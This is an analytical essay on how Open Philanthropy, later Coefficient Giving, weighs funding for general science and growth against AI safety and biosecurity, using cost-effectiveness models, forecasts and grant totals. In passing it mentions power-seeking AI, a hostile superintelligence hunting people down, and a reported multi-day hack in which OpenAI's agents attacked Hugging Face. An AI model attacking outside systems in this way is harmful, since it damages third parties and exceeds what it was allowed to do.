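Matt Clancy, an economist who joined Open Philanthropy in 2022 to lead its innovation policy programme, gave a hypothetical calculation in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He said the world spends about $360 billion a year on science. If spending $1 billion a year on improving scientific institutions made all of that science 10% more productive, it would be like having another $36 billion of science a year. If each dollar of science produces $70 of value, the gain would be about $2.5 trillion a year, or more than 2,000 times the cost.

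Clancy said he was making up the 10%, but the spending would still reach 1000X if the improvement were only 4%. A $10 million grant would need to make the world's science about 0.04% more productive, after allowing for the chance that it achieves nothing. A change that small would be almost impossible to detect, so a funder would have to judge the effect in advance and might never learn whether it was right. That is awkward for the side of the foundation that gave more weight to evidence and track record.

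### If research brings advanced AI sooner

Davidson's estimate of 45X leaves out the most extreme possibilities, good and bad. He warned that some research, such as experiments that make viruses more dangerous, could do enough harm to reverse his conclusion. He also left out the possibility that R&D hastens a technology that makes growth much faster, such as AI that does research by itself. In that case R&D could be worth more than 100 times his estimate, and even direct funding would easily pass the bar.

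Davidson gave this possibility no weight because of worldview diversification. The GHW team did not want its priorities to depend on a forecast that few people outside the foundation shared. That reason has weakened as more people have come to expect such AI soon. His other reason was that, for someone who does expect it, Open Philanthropy "currently, and in my view correctly, prioritizes reducing risks over accelerating timelines". This is his most direct answer to the choice between general progress and targeted work, and it does not come from his model. He cited a colleague's draft report on the danger of AI that seeks power and two of Karnofsky's blog posts in support.

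R&D might still be the best choice overall if it ranked a good second under both worldviews. In a note, Davidson considered a weighted sum of the two and thought R&D would fall short there too, because it was about ten times worse than the GHW bar and, to longtermists, looked significantly worse than the alternatives. With equal weights, an option that is 60% as good as the best choice under each worldview can beat options that are best under only one, but an option that is only 10% as good under one has to be nearly the best under the other. This reasoning is sound for R&D in general, though Davidson estimated R&D's value only under the GHW worldview, and it does not apply to advocacy that passes the GHW bar by itself.

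### Clancy's model of dangerous science

Clancy (2024) asked in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* whether faster science might do more harm than good. Suppose a grant speeds up science enough that terrorists can design deadly viruses in nine years instead of ten. If AI that can defend against those viruses arrives in the tenth year, the grant has exposed the world to a danger it would otherwise have avoided. Some of Clancy's colleagues worried about this. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that if science turned out to be harmful on balance, Open Philanthropy might move the money to something unrelated, such as farm animal welfare, or to helping scientists choose safer subjects, but would not obstruct science.

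Funding only safe research is not a complete answer, because visas for scientists or better peer review speed up all kinds of work. Safe research is also hard to identify in advance. Video games created demand for chips that do many calculations at once, and people put huge amounts of text online for harmless reasons, but together these made large language models possible. Clancy left the dangers of AI out of his model because companies drive AI progress, and the reforms he had in mind would mostly affect universities.

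The model compares the world as it is with one where science stops for a year. The pause eventually lowers incomes by 0.25% and delays health improvements by about seven months. These losses begin after 74 years, since a discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person. In return, the world gets an extra year before the "time of perils", when many more people can engineer deadly viruses. Clancy assumed this period would begin in about 15 years.

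He explains the trade-off with a story about a parent whose child will be born just as the danger begins. Delaying the danger by a year spares the child one year's risk of dying. If the child died, a grandchild would never be born either, so the expected harm from a year of science is twice that risk. The benefits reach only the grandchild, whose life is about 0.125% better through higher income and 0.26% better through longer life. Science is worth having if the extra risk of death is below half the sum of those two gains, or about 0.2% a year.

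Clancy estimated the actual risk from a 2022 tournament in which 170 people forecast threats to humanity, argued with one another and revised their answers. About half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions. The rest were specialists, only 14 of them in biosecurity. He had to make many assumptions to turn the forecasts into yearly risks.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
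|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly risk of dying in an engineered pandemic | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly risk of extinction from one | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| How much the future must be worth for faster science to do net harm, in years of present world welfare | 19,000 to 91,000 | 95 to 472 |

The risk in the first row equals a repeat of covid's 2021 death toll every 48 years, according to the superforecasters, or about every two and a half years, according to the experts. Even the experts' figure is too low to outweigh the benefits of science. According to Clancy's forum summary of the original *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks* (2024), science does more good than harm as long as the extra risk of death is below 0.2 to 0.5% a year. His May 2024 revision lowered this break-even point to roughly 0.13 to 0.15%, and his preferred value for a dollar of science fell from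 220X to between 60X and 70X. The conclusion about ordinary deaths did not change, but the break-even point is now only about three and a half times the experts' forecast, down from five times.

### Why extinction decides the result

Whether faster science is worth an added risk of extinction depends on the value of the future that extinction would destroy. Clancy measured this value in years of welfare for the present world population. On the experts' forecast, anyone who thinks the future is worth more than a few hundred such years should not want faster science. On the superforecasters' forecast, the threshold is tens of thousands of years. Cowen once said he expected something like 10 billion people to live on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. If he is right about that and the experts are right about the risk, that would weaken his own case for growth.

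Readers of the forum summary objected that a high threshold of this kind is easy to reach. If people settle space and the population grows a thousandfold, a century would be worth 100,000 years at today's population. They also objected that discounting the future at a constant 1% a year gives almost no weight to a civilisation 10,000 years away. Others defended discounting as a way to allow for our ignorance of how today's actions will turn out. That is reasonable for most policies, but much less so for extinction, whose effects would certainly last. Clancy noted that even a one in a trillion chance of settling the galaxy could make much smaller risks decisive. A committed longtermist can therefore take little reassurance about faster science from the model, whichever group made the better forecasts.

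Clancy thought there was a 75% chance that the superforecasters were closer to the truth than the experts. Participants who were most worried about AI also gave much higher chances of disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests a general pessimism. He thought pessimists might be more likely to become experts on catastrophe. If the experts were right, he thought there was a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries had already happened, so slowing science would no longer help. If those discoveries had not happened yet, he thought there was a 50% chance that faster science would reduce the danger in the long run. These estimates left a probability of about 6% that faster science was not worth the risk of extinction.

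Clancy declined to multiply this 6% by the value of the future because he distrusted models that go so far beyond historical experience. A longtermist would find it harder to set aside, since a 6% chance of bringing extinction closer could outweigh everything else in the calculation. But by Clancy's own estimates, there is an equal chance that the experts are right and faster science makes extinction less likely, so the answer depends on which effect is larger.

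Faster science might also reduce these risks, much as Karnofsky argued in 2013 that faster progress shortens the time between a danger and the defence against it. Clancy points to evidence that scientists quickly shift their work towards serious threats. About 5% of new academic papers after May 2020 concerned covid, and American funding for research on infectious disease rose sharply in response to AIDS and again when the government feared bioterrorism. The experts in the tournament also expected the yearly chance of a major engineered pandemic to fall by about two thirds after 2050. But much of the response to AIDS and covid came after people had started dying, which would be too late if the first attack were severe enough. Clancy also calculated that a programme which brings the danger forward by a year must cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2% to offset this, whereas a year of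 science typically cuts ordinary mortality risks by about 0.26%.

He preferred to fund faster science and protection against its dangers separately, without worrying much about how one affects the other. This makes sense if the two effects on extinction risk roughly cancel, and it suits a foundation that already budgets for the two kinds of work separately.

The timing of AI also affects the model. Clancy assumed a 2% chance each year, mostly because of AI, that the world changes so much that past trends stop being useful. That gives present trends a 22% chance of lasting the 74 years until the benefits of science arrive, and a 74% chance of lasting the 15 years until the danger begins. At 5% a year, those chances fall to about 2% and 46%. Earlier AI therefore removes most of the benefit of funding general science now, but leaves much of the biological danger in place.

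### What the longtermist side knew about its own spending

The longtermist team had no estimate as detailed as Davidson's or Clancy's. Ajeya Cotra was trying to work out what its "last dollar" would achieve, meaning the least valuable grant it would make if it spent all of its money. In a January 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, she estimated roughly $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point off the risk of extinction. She based this on one kind of spending, research to speed up the response to new pathogens, which could absorb a great deal of money. She regarded the estimate as conservative and thought that work on AI currently did more good per dollar. A week later, in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, she listed the question among the things she was still working on (Cotra, 2021).

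Cotra's method was much rougher than Davidson's because he could use decades of data on research and productivity, while nobody has a record of extinctions prevented per dollar. Cotra said in the interview that near-termist staff worked through lists of hundreds of causes and calculated how many lives each could improve, while longtermist staff put most of their effort into persuading people to work on problems that hardly anyone studied. She mainly wanted to know whether the longtermist side could spend the whole fortune usefully. A conservative estimate can help answer that, but it is less useful for deciding which grants to refuse.

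Cotra's figure can still be compared roughly with the others. On the scale that Clancy took from Open Philanthropy, a year of healthy life is worth as much as giving a dollar each to 100,000 people who earn $50,000. A year of life for 8 billion people is then worth $800 trillion. If saving the world costs $200 trillion, as Cotra estimated, each future year at today's population and income adds 4X. Counting only the 40 or so years that the average living person has left gives 160X, which is far below the GHW bar but better than Davidson's 45X for R&D. The pathogen research reaches 1000X if the future is worth 250 years like this one, and does far better if civilisation lasts for millennia. If the true cost is ten times Cotra's estimate, the 160X becomes 16X, and the future has to be worth 2,500 years to reach 1000X.

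## Where the grants went

In 2025 the foundation committed $351 million to AI safety and security and $65 million to biosecurity, while its two growth programmes together planned to spend about $50 million a year. The gap widened in 2026, with AI commitments on track to pass $1 billion for the year, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The foundation committed $352 million to AI in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

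### The totals and the 2018 plan

The table lists these figures beside the running totals from Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* and the foundation's announcements about growth. A commitment is a promise to pay, sometimes over several years. For example, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive its latest $68 million over three years.

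| Area | What it covers | Running total | Recent or planned giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Technical safety, security and building up the field; the running total also covers policy | Over $450 million given by spring 2025 | Committed: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, on track for over $1 billion in 2026 |
| Biosecurity | Preventing, detecting and responding to catastrophic outbreaks, especially engineered ones | Over $260 million given by mid-2026 | Grantmaking: $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025, over $150 million in 2026 by about September |
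| Housing policy | Campaigns and research to allow more homebuilding | Almost $27 million in grants, 2015 to March 2025 | Now part of the Abundance & Growth Fund |
| Innovation policy | Think tanks, skilled immigration and research on how to fund science | Over $20 million in grants, 2021 to March 2025 | Now part of the Abundance & Growth Fund |
| Abundance & Growth Fund | Housing and innovation policy, plus energy, clinical trials and government capacity | Began in March 2025 | Pledged: at least $120 million over three years |
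| Growth in poorer countries | Work to speed up economic growth there | Exploratory grants before 2025 | Planned: at least $30 million over three years |

The table leaves out scientific and medical research, which mixes general progress with work on particular diseases. The public grants database also generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures, and those other donors supplied about 15% of the funds in 2024 (Berger 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*).

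In 2018 the foundation expected to put at least half of its capital into longtermist work. Early giving was well below that. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites an outside count in which AI safety received $336 million, or 12%, of about $2.8 billion given from 2017 to 2024. Using the foundation's own higher AI total and adding all of its biosecurity giving up to mid-2026 would bring the two areas to only about a quarter of that $2.8 billion. In 2025 they made up roughly two fifths of the just over $1 billion in giving that Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports for that year. These figures leave out some other longtermist grants, such as support for effective altruism groups.

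This is consistent with the 2018 plan, which covered all the capital the foundation would eventually spend, including money it was saving for later. Funding to help the poor also grew alongside AI funding. In what it called a one-off surge, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, about as much as it expected to commit to AI. General progress got much less. At their planned rates, the two growth programmes would spend about 1/23 of what went to AI and biosecurity in 2026.

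That ratio is weak evidence of how highly the foundation valued each kind of work. Changing a zoning law may take a few organisers and lawyers, while AI safety groups have to buy computing power and compete with AI companies for staff. Berger's first housing grants were small, but they made the foundation the YIMBY movement's biggest funder. Some of the best grants in any field also have to wait until somebody finds a founder, and in 2026 the AI and biosecurity team said its main limit was staff time.

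Each donor's preferences also shape the budgets. Berger wrote that, as a result, the split between causes was less and less what the foundation's leaders would choose freely. Good Ventures turns down some AI grants that the staff like, such as grants to some conservative groups working on AI policy, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Partly for this reason, the staff thought they could usually offer outside donors AI grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures was funding.

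Changes within one programme are more informative, particularly when the people in charge explain them. Berger had spent most of his career at Open Philanthropy on global health and wellbeing, and at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In the 2025 letter he admitted that people who expected advanced AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. The rise in AI spending reflects both that change of mind and Good Ventures' wish to give faster.

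### Three grants

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab. Karnofsky joined the lab's board as part of the arrangement. OpenAI's backers had already announced $1 billion in pledges, and Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, through influence over OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI.

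Critics in the AI safety community later argued that the grant had given money and credibility to a company that sped up the race to build powerful AI. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have found the money anyway, and that a seat on the board was worth the money. The seat's value is hard to judge from outside, but influence through the board had limits. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021 and was among the directors who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

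It was also unclear at the time whether speeding up AI would help or hurt. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen quote a 2020 post in which Luke Muehlhauser, by then on the foundation's staff, was still asking that question. Faster AI might bring growth and make politics less of a fight over fixed resources, or it might leave too little time to make the technology safe. A funder that can't tell which, but pays for access to a leading lab, is betting that it can steer the lab later. By 2026 the foundation was paying for outside scrutiny. It planned to give more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a safety lab whose chief scientist had helped investigate a multi-day hack in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

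In biosecurity, the foundation supported the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which works on the danger of mirror bacteria. Nobody has made these cells, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. The group worked with more than 30 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, who published a warning in *Science* and a 300-page technical report in 2024. This is close to the exception Karnofsky allowed in 2013 for dangers that people spot early and have a plan to meet, and the first step of this plan is not to create the bacteria. Other biosecurity grants pay for more conventional policy work, such as $4.6 million in January 2025 for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (Longterm Wiki, 2026).

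Open Philanthropy was one of the founding donors to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Caleb Watney co-founded in 2022. The institute works on skilled immigration, AI and metascience (the study of how to fund and do science better), rather than on preventing a single danger. In 2023 it formed a partnership with the National Science Foundation, a large American research funder, to test ways of supporting risky projects that might bring large benefits. A funder can check whether such a partnership happened, but it may take decades to find out whether it led to better science. Clancy was also a senior fellow at the institute, so the foundation's praise for its record is not fully independent.

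### Why biosecurity covers more than extinction

A strict longtermist might object to much of the biosecurity work. If humanity would eventually recover from any disaster that left survivors, a pandemic that killed a billion people would matter far less for the long run than extinction. Muehlhauser had made a version of this argument for concentrating on AI, reasoning that people could survive a terrible plague in bunkers with stored food, but a hostile superintelligence could go looking for them.

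Nick Beckstead, who worked on catastrophic risks for the foundation, replied in 2015 in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*. He accepted for the sake of argument that the long-run future matters most, but not that civilization would certainly recover from a disaster short of extinction. He argued that disasters that kill hundreds of millions are much more likely than extinction, except perhaps in the case of AI, so even a small chance of never fully recovering from one could make them about as important as extinction.

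Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one in 1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills everyone and a one in 20 chance of one that kills hundreds of millions. If civilisation fails to recover from the smaller disaster 2% of the time, each adds one in 1,000 to the risk of losing a good future. If it fails to recover only 0.1% of the time, the pandemic that kills everyone adds 20 times as much risk as the smaller one. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the chance of recovery, and Beckstead admitted that his own estimate was highly uncertain.

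He doubted recovery because nobody really understands why science, living standards and tolerance advanced so quickly in recent centuries. The 1918 flu and the two world wars each killed about 5% of the world's population or less, so they are little evidence of how the world would recover from something much worse. The Black Death killed a larger share, but it came before the rapid progress began. A catastrophe might destroy the few places where people know how to do innovative science, or shift power from open societies to dictatorships. Even a long pause in progress could be dangerous if people kept the weapons they already had.

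A smaller disaster might also help, by serving as a warning or by giving institutions more time to mature before dangerous technology arrives. Beckstead thought warnings mostly helped with the same kind of danger, since the 1918 flu did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. In the comments on his post, Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, agreed with most of the argument but said a donor should ask where extra money would help most. Governments rarely give special priority to the worst cases, so those might offer better opportunities. Beckstead replied that when he looked at particular risks, the smaller catastrophes were about as neglected.

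His argument also supports broad improvement. If progress is fragile and valuable, a longtermist has a reason to directly support the institutions behind it. Beckstead thought it was very hard to prepare for a technology like advanced AI decades ahead, but that the quality of the people and institutions handling it was "robustly important". This argument for general progress was stronger in 2015 than it is now, when many people expect such AI within a few years.

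### The Abundance and Growth Fund

Open Philanthropy made its largest commitment to general progress in the rich world in March 2025, when it promised to spend at least $120 million over three years to speed up economic growth and science and lower the cost of living (Coefficient Giving, *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund*, 2025). Good Ventures committed $60 million, and other private donors matched it, including Patrick Collison, who helped start the progress studies movement. The money would nearly triple the foundation's earlier commitments to housing and innovation policy, though Berger said Good Ventures' own share would rise only from about $15 million to $20 million a year.

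The foundation's first reason was that economic growth has transformed living standards, and that new ideas drive growth while bad rules slow it. It cited an estimate by the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers that each dollar of research returns $14.40 to society. It also saw a political opening, because Kamala Harris had campaigned on cutting red tape for housing, officials in the Trump administration wanted to build more energy infrastructure, and a cross-party "abundance" movement was growing. Finally, a pooled fund against lead poisoning had gone well, and donors were willing to try another. The foundation chose three years because that was long enough to see early results and short enough to change course if the politics shifted.

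The announcement did not discuss catastrophic risk or compare the fund with work on AI safety or biosecurity. When readers asked whether the fund was as cost-effective as the foundation's other work, Berger answered using the GHW standard. The GHW bar had risen to about 2,100X, and the foundation valued average science funding at 70X, so an innovation grant had to do about 30 times as much good as paying for research directly. He thought scepticism about this was reasonable, but that some grants could meet the bar.

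For housing, the foundation valued one extra home in an expensive American city at just over $400,000. A grant would pass if it produced one extra home for every $200 spent. By that test, the $27 million spent over the previous decade needed to produce about 135,000 extra homes. City planners expected City of Yes to add 80,000 homes over 15 years, but the grantees can claim only part of the credit. SB 79 and the other reforms might well make up the difference. These figures are forecasts, since most of the homes have not been built yet, and the test does not measure effects on the long-run future.

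### Paying for progress and safety at once

Later in 2025, Berger and Emily Oehlsen gave the fullest explanation of how the two kinds of work fit together, in *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*. Oehlsen was by then the foundation's president and oversaw its work on AI and biosecurity. She and Berger argued that markets and governments underfund both new ideas and protection from disaster, because the benefits spread to people who don't pay. Safety can also help progress. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, public backlash helped stop new nuclear plants in America for decades. But rules meant to protect people can also do harm, and Berger and Oehlsen gave the example of environmental reviews that now delay clean energy.

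Berger and Oehlsen were more worried about biological risks than Clancy had been. The biosecurity team thought he had used forecasts that badly underestimated the danger of engineered pandemics, and Berger and Oehlsen found this unusually plausible. They also saw no principled reason to leave hard-to-forecast extreme risks out of the calculation.

Their remedy was to spend about 20% of the metascience money on work that should improve biosecurity, which they believed was enough to make the whole portfolio reduce biological risk. This is right only if, on average, a dollar of protective work reduces the risk at least four times as much as a dollar of the other work increases it. That could easily be true, since most of the science the grants would improve has nothing to do with dangerous viruses, but they published no estimate. They also said they hadn't chosen the protective projects to be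 the best available for biosecurity.

Berger and Oehlsen described no similar offset for AI. They mentioned with approval a grant that supports skilled immigration, so that America and other democracies can attract the best AI researchers. That could speed up AI in the countries where it is already moving fastest. They thought it very important for democracies to keep their lead, the concern Karnofsky had warned people not to overrate. Still, they devoted most of the AI money to preventing disasters, because companies already had every incentive to make the technology more powerful.

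In October 2025 the AI programme changed its name from Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence to Navigating Transformative AI. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) explained that some people had wrongly thought the foundation opposed technology. The priorities stayed the same, but the staff wanted room to fund work on AI's benefits. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a later call for proposals of this kind, worth $10 million to $30 million, on how advances in AI could improve health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries.

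The safety work grew much faster. The technical team's giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, after Berger admitted that the team had been slow to see that better models made safety research more productive. In March 2026 he warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By about September the foundation had approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. It had also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute, 12 days after first speaking to him. A new team under Claire Zabel was planning for the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a few years.

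The growth fund spent its first year mainly building a team and widening its scope. Clancy became its permanent head in May 2025, and Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the New Leader of Our Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) listed energy, health care, government capacity and job mobility as possible new areas. The team hired several writers and policy researchers and started a blog. Coefficient Giving also announced that the team had built a tool for estimating the value of speeding up American technological progress by 5% for one year.

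In July 2026 the foundation put Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress in charge of both the fund and its American AI policy work. In Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he argued that "good outcomes are correlated", because almost every policy goal, from housing to AI, depends on wiser and more capable institutions. Berger had doubted in 2021 that a donor could tell whether such broad work was helping the distant future. Watney can look for clearer results in his job, such as new laws and organisations, but those would show only that policy had changed.
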